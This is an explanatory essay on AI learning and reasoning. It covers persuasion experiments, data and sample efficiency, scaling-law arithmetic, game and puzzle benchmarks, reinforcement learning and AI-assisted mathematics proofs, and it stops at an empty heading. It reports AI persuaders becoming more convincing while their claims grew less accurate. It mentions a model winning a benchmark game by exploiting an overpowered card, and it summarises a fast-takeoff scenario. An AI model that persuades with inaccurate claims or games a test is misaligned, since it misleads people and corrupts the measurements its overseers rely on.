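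New tasks are hard because nobody can write examples of them in advance, though AI can still do some of them. Nobody had solved OpenAI's fluid-flow problem before, but the agents' general mathematical skill carried over to it, and Lean could check the result. Patel is more concerned with ordinary jobs, where people make many small judgements that change from day to day and have no automatic checker.

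### A test of the data advantage: persuasion

Political arguments draw on facts from many fields, so a model that has read widely might persuade people well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

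The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses, but the AI systems were still more persuasive. They moved opinion by about 14 points compared with a neutral conversation, 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. They also tested a restricted AI, which had to write short messages and wait before replying, as the debaters did.

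| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying a large amount of information quickly. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between people and AI.

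The result gives little evidence that the AI argued more skilfully. It also suggests that knowledge alone was not enough, since the restricted AI was trained on just as much text and only tied. But the debaters had time to study a few known topics, which removed most of the benefit of the AI's broader knowledge. That knowledge might have helped more if they had not been able to prepare. The experiment also can't separate the effects of speed and length, because the restriction changed both.

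An earlier study by the same group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A tenfold increase in pre-training compute added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Teaching a model to use its knowledge seems to have mattered more than giving it more knowledge.

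The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Some of what looks like a knowledge advantage is therefore an ability to produce plausible claims quickly.

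Facts also explain less of AI's persuasiveness when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked people to sign real petitions. Facts about the issue were the least effective of eight strategies, raising signatures by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the strategies. In the last of the experiments with human persuaders, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The AI was told to explain what a donation achieves, but participants also rated it higher on other kinds of encouragement, such as helping them plan to give. The researchers did not slow the AI down in that experiment, so the reason for its lead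 is less clear.

A large supply of facts is less persuasive to a listener who needs particular ones. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had to persuade a rational computer program that needed specific information and could penalise irrelevant facts. The model failed because it disclosed a great deal without working out what information the program lacked, although the same approach succeeded with human listeners.

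### The scholar and the thinker

A scholar of average ability who remembers every book in every library would outperform a brilliant thinker who has read very little when someone has already written down the answer. Examples include naming a rare disease, finding an old legal precedent and listing 37 arguments for a policy in 15 minutes. The scholar can also solve some problems that seem to need originality. A problem that is new to engineers may be one that chemists solved decades ago, and the scholar has read both literatures.

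A system that reasons better outperforms one that has learned more from training data when existing sources don't answer a question or contradict each other. Examples are solving a puzzle with unfamiliar rules, finding a proof that needs a new idea, and persuading a listener who will be convinced only by the one fact they lack. The stronger reasoner can also search for information, which narrows the more knowledgeable system's lead on questions where it is obvious what to look up. Search helps much less with a disease that was absent from the reasoner's training data.

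Pre-training makes a model resemble the scholar, and reinforcement learning adds some of the thinker's skill on tasks that a checker can score. The scholar would still struggle with the biologist's slides, because no library describes how that laboratory prepares them. But the thinker might learn to recognise the cells after a few corrections.

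## How much data AI needs to learn something new

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to become competent at something new. Suppose a new technician in the biologist's laboratory can recognise macrophages after 50 corrected slides, and a model needs 50,000 to do as well. The technician is a thousand times more sample-efficient at this task, even if the model knows far more biology. ARC Prize, which builds tests of this ability, follows the AI researcher François Chollet in defining intelligence this way, as the rate at which a learner turns information from its surroundings into working behaviour.

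People often confuse sample efficiency with knowledge, because knowledge reduces how much new data a learner needs. A Spanish speaker learns Italian faster than a Japanese speaker without being better at learning languages. Sample efficiency also differs from generalisation, which is how well a learner handles cases unlike its examples. Two models might each need 1,000 photographs to recognise cows in fields, but only one might then recognise a cow on a beach.

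In-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its current input, can be very sample-efficient. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading the manual once. Training is much less sample-efficient, and developers may need thousands of examples to build a skill into the model's parameters. People often disagree about whether AI learns slowly because some are measuring training and others are measuring in-context learning.

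### How many words a person needs

Patel compares the language data that people and models receive in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, by his estimate, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The sum holds up: 18 years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the ratios are:

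10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000

Patel calls this "close to a million fold", but a millionfold gap would take 200 trillion tokens. He also counts each word as one token, when an English word averages about 1.3, and correcting for this shrinks the gap by roughly a quarter. His figure for people may be too high, though. Recordings by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) suggest that young children hear a few million words a year from adults, compared with nearly 12 million at Patel's rate.

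A bigger problem is that the two learners end up knowing different things. The model also learns tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages from its trillions of tokens, so part of the gap comes from the breadth of what it learns. A strict comparison would count only the data each learner needs to reach the same competence.

Single skills get closer to that. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel also counts the 16 years of seeing and moving that came first, and he still puts the data behind Tesla's and Waymo's driving systems at 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, or more. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its system switched on, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the teenager's total. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, which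 at the same speed is only some 70 times the teenager's hours, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

Patel's other example is robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended physical work. Similarly, a student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice, but a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

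### Evolution and the senses

The usual objection is that people don't start from nothing. On this view, the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain were humanity's pre-training.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for the parameters of a leading model. The genome is even smaller than he says, about 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters carries only two bits. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good signals of what to learn from, and that the brain still does the equivalent of training within one lifetime.

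A small genome could still give a large head start, because a few general assumptions can save a learner a great deal of data. Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how heavily people rely on such assumptions by disguising the objects in a simple video game, so that players couldn't recognise a ladder or a monster on sight. The time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Their ability to learn was unchanged, but they couldn't use some of the knowledge they usually bring to a game. The experiment doesn't show whether that knowledge came from the genome or from childhood.

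Patel's second reply to the evolution argument is stronger. If models needed trillions of tokens only to catch up with evolution, they should learn quickly after reading them. Yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to teach a pre-trained model one more skill, while an educated adult can learn a new programming language without 100 professors.

Another objection is that a child also sees, hears and touches. Patel estimates that this sensory experience is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would cut the gap to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold. Counting the data in bits instead of tokens can close the gap altogether. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, that comes to about 2,400 trillion bits by the age of 12. Forty trillion tokens of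 text, at roughly 4 bits of information each, contain 160 trillion bits, so by this count the child receives 15 times as much data as the model.

But most of those bits can't contribute much to general intelligence, because vision supplies nearly all of them and people blind from birth reason as well as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. The sensory objection may explain more in driving and robotics, where the learner has to master sight and movement.

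### Whether a larger model would need less data

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token. If a synapse does about the same job as a parameter, people may learn from little data simply because their brains are large.

A scaling law can test this. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and researchers call it the Chinchilla law after a model from the same paper:

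loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training can remove. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

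Start from a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss for its training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can trade 1% more parameters for 1% less data. At the optimum, that trade neither raises nor lowers the loss, which requires

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a = 0.82 times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term.

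Now let N go to infinity. The parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss exceeds its old value. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that produces this,

(D/D′)^b = 1.82

D/D′ = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data than the compute-optimal one. Patel puts the figure at roughly 10. It depends only on the two exponents, not on E, A or B. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the figure to about 7.

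With 10 trillion training tokens and the original constants, the numbers look like this:

| | Compute-optimal model | Infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 87 billion | No limit |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 1.17 trillion |
| Parameter term | 0.0775 | 0 |
| Data term | 0.0941 | 0.1716 |
| Loss | 1.862 | 1.862 |

Even a model with infinitely many parameters would need nearly 6,000 times the 200 million words that a person gets. A model the size of the brain, with 20 times the optimal number of parameters, would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 4.5. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

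The calculation makes several assumptions, and its result depends more on the starting model than Patel acknowledges. Developers often make models smaller than the compute-optimal size and train them on extra data, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a possible 55-fold reduction in data. Driving systems are an extreme case, since the network has to fit on a computer inside the car. Their small size probably explains some of their need for data.

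Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether it holds for models thousands of times larger. It also assumes that the model trains on each token once and that the network and training method stay the same. It describes average error on ordinary text, which may be a poor guide to how fast a model learns a new skill. But if the formula is even roughly right, adding parameters alone would leave most of the gap in place.

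### Replaying old experience

People also go over things in their heads. The brain replays recent events during rest and sleep, and a chess player can analyse a lost game for days. If people rehearse each experience many times, a count of words heard or hours driven understates how much material they learn from.

Machines can do this too. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from Wang and colleagues (2024), learns a model of how a game works and uses it to plan. As it improves, it re-evaluates its old moves and learns from them again. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its margin over random play on the median game was 29% larger than a human reference player's. It did badly in games where rewards were rare and players had to explore, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 and the human scored about 70,000.

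Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses real attempts at tasks, and pre-training has relied on new text because it was plentiful. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. In a method from Yang and colleagues (2025), a model learns how related documents in a collection resemble each other, then writes more documents of the same kind to train on. On average, this produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought. Developers could therefore make training more sample-efficient, but both methods use more compute per real document, and neither comes near a 50,000-fold gain in sample efficiency.

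Replay doesn't remove the difference between people and models, either. Rehearsal takes time, and someone replaying a chess game in their head takes in little else. Even if a person rehearsed every experience 100 times, 200 million words would become 20 billion, which is still 1/500 of 10 trillion.

### Learning within a session

All these comparisons concern training. But a new employee arrives already educated, and the AI equivalent is a trained model that has to learn something unfamiliar from its input and its own notes. If models do this well, developers need to train on the trillions of tokens only once, and every later use draws on that training.

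Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness. A person takes two to four hours to play through the section used in the test and can achieve up to 21 objectives. The models had the rulebook, a card database and the map. They played the section 10 or 30 times, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

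In July 2026, Epoch AI found no visible learning in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player completed. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

The models kept making the same mistakes. Hazards in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds, closer to random play, which loses 3.5 cards a round. The models also experimented very little. Players choose a deck before they start, and the best decks may yield twice as many objectives as the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in 50% to 100%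 of its practice games.

Poor note-taking explained only part of this. Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of, but they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that Epoch AI has changed the test a good deal since then. The score is now the better of the last two playthroughs. To measure learning, the researchers compare models that get 10 playthroughs with models that get only two and must do their best at once. They also found that technical settings affected scores. When a model's input grows too long, software replaces the older part with a summary, and doing this sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, concluded that the set-up might be holding models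 back. It also found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes.

The results also changed quickly. According to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players skip much of what the test should measure. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives when given 10 playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over 10 playthroughs.

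The human results in that comparison come from 13 people who each played for up to 60 hours under similar conditions. Epoch AI measured their learning as the improvement from their first two games to their final two. The players knew that the first games didn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them and appeared to learn more than they did. If so, the figures understate how close the models are to people.

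The change has been even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder reported that when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all 135 environments and every leading model scored below 1%. That score exaggerated the gap because it squares a model's efficiency relative to people, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level gets 1% for it.

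By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The people in the comparison were members of the public who had finished the level, and ARC Prize had not selected them for skill at puzzles. Astra kept compact notes, in a kind of algebra, on where objects were and what each control did.

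Memory again made a large difference. Astra scored 99.9% at best when the software kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote.

Counting actions measures sample efficiency, or how much experience a learner needs, but not how much the learner thinks between actions. Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. The games are also small and follow fixed rules. ARC Prize has published some of them, so training on similar games may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the results cast doubt on the claim that AI always needs more experience than people to learn something unfamiliar.

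Neither test shows that a model can keep what it learns, because the lessons are only in its notes and summaries. A person who plays for 40 hours is still better at the game the following year without rereading anything.

### A new algorithm or steady improvement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, draws a far more dramatic conclusion from the way people learn. He defends a scenario that was common in the field a decade or two ago, in which a small team, using very little compute, builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. "Foom" is the nickname for that jump.

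Byrnes thinks that the brain runs a learning algorithm nobody has yet discovered, and that language models are not leading towards it. According to Shapira's summary of Byrnes's position in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he believes that language models will level off before they become truly dangerous, and that the threat will come from "brain-like" systems that use actor-critic reinforcement learning. In that method, one part of the system chooses actions and another learns to predict how well things will turn out, which lets the system learn from an action before the final result is known.

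Byrnes guesses that such a system could match a person while running on one consumer gaming chip, and that even training it from scratch would need no more hardware than that. If he is right, enough hardware already exists to run an enormous number of these systems, and trends in today's models are a poor guide to how fast takeoff would be. He bases his guess mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain performs. The brain's sample efficiency also supports it, since the brain learns much more than today's models do from the same amount of data.

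He applies this to driving. He accepts that a teenager's 20 or 30 hours of lessons is the wrong figure to compare with Tesla's billions of miles, because the teenager has also lived for 16 years. But no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Tesla and Waymo did.

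Whether this supports a takeoff on a single chip depends on why people are so sample-efficient. If the brain's size is a large part of the reason, a comparable model would need around 100 trillion parameters. At four bits each, these would fill the memory of more than 1,500 high-end gaming cards. Known methods of saving data, such as replay and imagined practice, also use more compute per example. For Byrnes to be right, there must be an algorithm that saves both data and compute. The Chinchilla calculation gives him some support because it suggests that size alone can't explain the gap, but it doesn't show that whatever else explains it would need little compute.

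Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has argued with Byrnes about this online. He agrees that AI is worse than the most capable people at learning new things, but he thinks the difference is a matter of degree and has been shrinking. He expects better training algorithms and more capable starting models to reduce the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, though he concedes that there is little public evidence of recent progress in the algorithms.

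Greenblatt also expects the difference to matter less for takeoff speed than Byrnes does. An AI that learns slowly could write its own practice material and train on it, much as AI developers do now. People rarely put that much work into learning a skill, because they can't copy it to anyone else.

The 2026 results on learning within a session fit Greenblatt's account better. Models went from no measurable learning at Earthborne Rangers to nearly human gains within months, without a brain-like system replacing the language model. For training, the evidence still favours Patel, who doubts that developers have made it much more sample-efficient in recent years. Byrnes's hypothesis is harder to test because it concerns an algorithm that nobody has found, so there is no trend to measure. Such an algorithm would speed up takeoff most in work that offers few examples and no easy way to practise,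 such as running a company or choosing a research direction.

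## Reasoning

Reasoning means working out a conclusion that is not already in memory from things that are. Most people can recall that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 47 × 83. Another way to find an answer is search, which means trying many candidates and checking each one, as a thief might do to open a combination lock. Choosing a research direction depends heavily on reasoning, because nobody has the right answer in memory and trying every option would take too long.

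### Telling reasoning from recall and search

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned its way there or recalled it. To rule out recall, researchers can disguise a familiar problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a test on a model with 20 billion parameters. The model saw pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the known facts. It chose correctly 87% of the time when the real names were visible, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced every name. Relativity was the exception, at 100% in both versions, because its formula is recognisable whatever letters are used.

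That looks like recall, but meaningful names may also help a model reason. Two of the five pairs were invented, so the model can't have remembered their outcomes, yet it got 83% on them while the names were visible. The model was far smaller than the leading ones.

A second approach is to test people and models on problems in a setting that is new to both. In an experiment described by the University of Amsterdam, Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave letter puzzles to children aged 7 to 9, adults and four AI models. For example, if "ab" changes to "ac", what should "gh" change to? The puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, then Greek letters and an invented alphabet of symbols. The children got about 67% right with the symbols, while the models sometimes fell below 20%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at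 length. This result is now out of date, since by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the median person.

Search can replace reasoning when answers are easy to check, but the amount of search needed grows quickly with the length of the problem. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and each step has ten plausible options, of which one is right. Someone who guesses blindly and can check only the finished proof needs about 10²⁰ attempts. Someone who picks the right option half the time needs about a million, and someone who is right nine times in ten needs about eight. Lean greatly reduces the search by rejecting invalid steps immediately, but it doesn't rule out valid steps that don't help complete the proof. So an operator with plenty of chips can make up for weak reasoning much more easily on short problems than on long ones.

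### How developers train models to reason

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers mostly teach this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

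In a common version, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. Nobody marks which steps mattered, but over many problems, useful habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end turn up more often in correct attempts and so become more common. Irrelevant steps turn up about equally in both, so their effects mostly cancel out.

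Longer chains of thought help because a network does a limited amount of computation per token. Each token passes through the same hundred or so layers, which is too few for a long calculation. To multiply 47 by 83, a model can write down 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 3 = 141, then use both results as input when it adds them to get 3,901. A long chain also gives the model room to notice a mistake, or to try another method when the first one fails, so longer thinking is partly a form of search.

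OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, gives a rough idea of how much training and extra attempts each contribute. On a difficult American school mathematics competition, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Training the model to reason came with a gain of 62 points, and choosing among 1,000 attempts added another 19. This comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of training, because even a single attempt by o1 used far more inference compute than one by GPT-4o.

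### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue and colleagues doubted that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. The base model might already solve the same problems before this training, but rarely. In that case, reinforcement learning would only make good solutions more frequent, and progress would slow once training had brought out most of what the base model could do. If reinforcement learning does add ability, a model could keep improving as long as developers had suitable tasks and compute.

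To find rare solutions, the researchers let each model try a problem many times. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with a chance p of success per attempt, the formula is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
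|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, because it has become reliable at problem A. With 256 attempts, the base model does better, because it will probably solve both problems at least once.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, success with a single attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success with 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems,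 the base model could also solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the model's working on 25 school problems that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. Correct code is even harder to guess, since it has to pass every test.

Distillation, by contrast, apparently taught a small model new methods. After training on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the small model solved more problems than its own base model, however many attempts both were allowed. But DeepSeek-R1 got much of its skill from reinforcement learning on its own, larger base model. Distillation can pass an ability to another model only after some model has acquired it.

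Several later papers disagree with the conclusion that the base model sets a ceiling. Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training on more varied tasks does add ability, including on problems their base model never solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems hid the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems the model already often solved could lower it.

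*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. Training samples a few attempts at each problem, so the model can settle on a common wrong approach before the rare correct one appears. The losses should therefore be concentrated in problems that the base model rarely solves. If this explanation is right, the losses come from a flaw in current training methods, which developers might fix, and they don't show that reinforcement learning can never add ability.

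The length of the problem may matter most. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long chain of reasoning succeeds only if nearly every step does, so the chance of success falls exponentially with length. If a solution needs 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 5 billion attempts, too rarely to observe in an experiment. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model succeeds 37% of the time. Training has taught it no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice.

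Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would find the right answer. They therefore used a realistic number of attempts, up to about a thousand, and limited each answer to about 16,000 tokens. Their result is well supported for small models on short problems, but it provides little evidence about agents that work for hours.

The argument has continued through the autumn of 2026. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a mathematical tradeoff for gains in single-attempt success and a limit on how many times the pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and found that training changed their answers but not their internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. That fits Yue's account, though arithmetic is a narrow case. The evidence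 so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable, and that greater reliability alone can be enough to solve much longer problems.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are a good test of reasoning because no model can have read the answer. But a model can still have read all the ideas it uses, as an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 showed. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the important zeros of a function called zeta lie on a single line. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

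Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but did not prove the hypothesis itself.

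Recall, search and reasoning all contributed to the proof. It combines recent published methods with a paper from 2000 by Enrico Bombieri, and Claude had to discard hundreds of ideas before it found the combination. But every specialist in the field had access to those papers, and none had combined them this way. The search was also small, since Claude produced 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 of the total for OpenAI's fluid-flow project.

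In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, covering many areas of mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Most results took an average of about three hours of the computation behind ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most problems needed only one prompt.

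A single prompt leaves little room for a person to steer, so these results are better evidence about the model alone than a long collaboration would be. They don't rule out search, because one prompt can start several lines of reasoning in parallel. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

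Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions.

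The work took about six weeks, and by Alpöge's account he and Claude contributed different things. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis, about equations in finite number systems. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, builds a function that equals zero many times over at each point of interest. This requires derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search towards a similar situation for whole numbers. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which would have √X links for a sum over the first X numbers.

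Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's choice of a strange construction looks like reasoning, since neither the published literature nor Alpöge's plan contained it. Knowledge also mattered, since the proof depends on a branch of mathematics that Alpöge admits to having little mastery of, and Claude supplied it. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but not whether Claude could have succeeded with someone like Sumner, or how much of the difference from August came from a better model.

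The proof also needs less reasoning than its length of 17 million lines suggests. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, less than 1/200 of the original length, and it passed Rubinstein's checks too. People are still working to understand the argument. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI tools, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove.

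### Medical diagnosis

To make a diagnosis, a doctor has to choose which facts to collect and draw conclusions from them. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), from Microsoft AI, describes a comparison of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with a group of general physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. The physicians had reference materials, so access to information alone does not explain the gap.

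Knowledge may still explain some of MAI-DxO's lead, since physicians can only look up diseases they think of. On more typical emergency cases, where rare diseases matter less, its lead over physicians was smaller, at 80% to 47%.

An earlier version of the system gives clearer evidence that reasoning matters. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues had one language model play five doctors. One kept a ranked list of possible diseases, one chose tests, one argued against the leading diagnosis, and the others watched costs and checked for errors. Compared with the same model working alone, this arrangement cut spending on tests by about 70% at similar accuracy. The model's parameters held the same knowledge in both cases, so the saving came from using it better.

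A general physician working alone is also a weak baseline for cases this hard, because hospitals send such patients to specialists, who discuss them with colleagues. The study shows that an AI outperformed doctors working alone, but it does not show that the AI would outperform a hospital's specialists working together.

### Open-ended work

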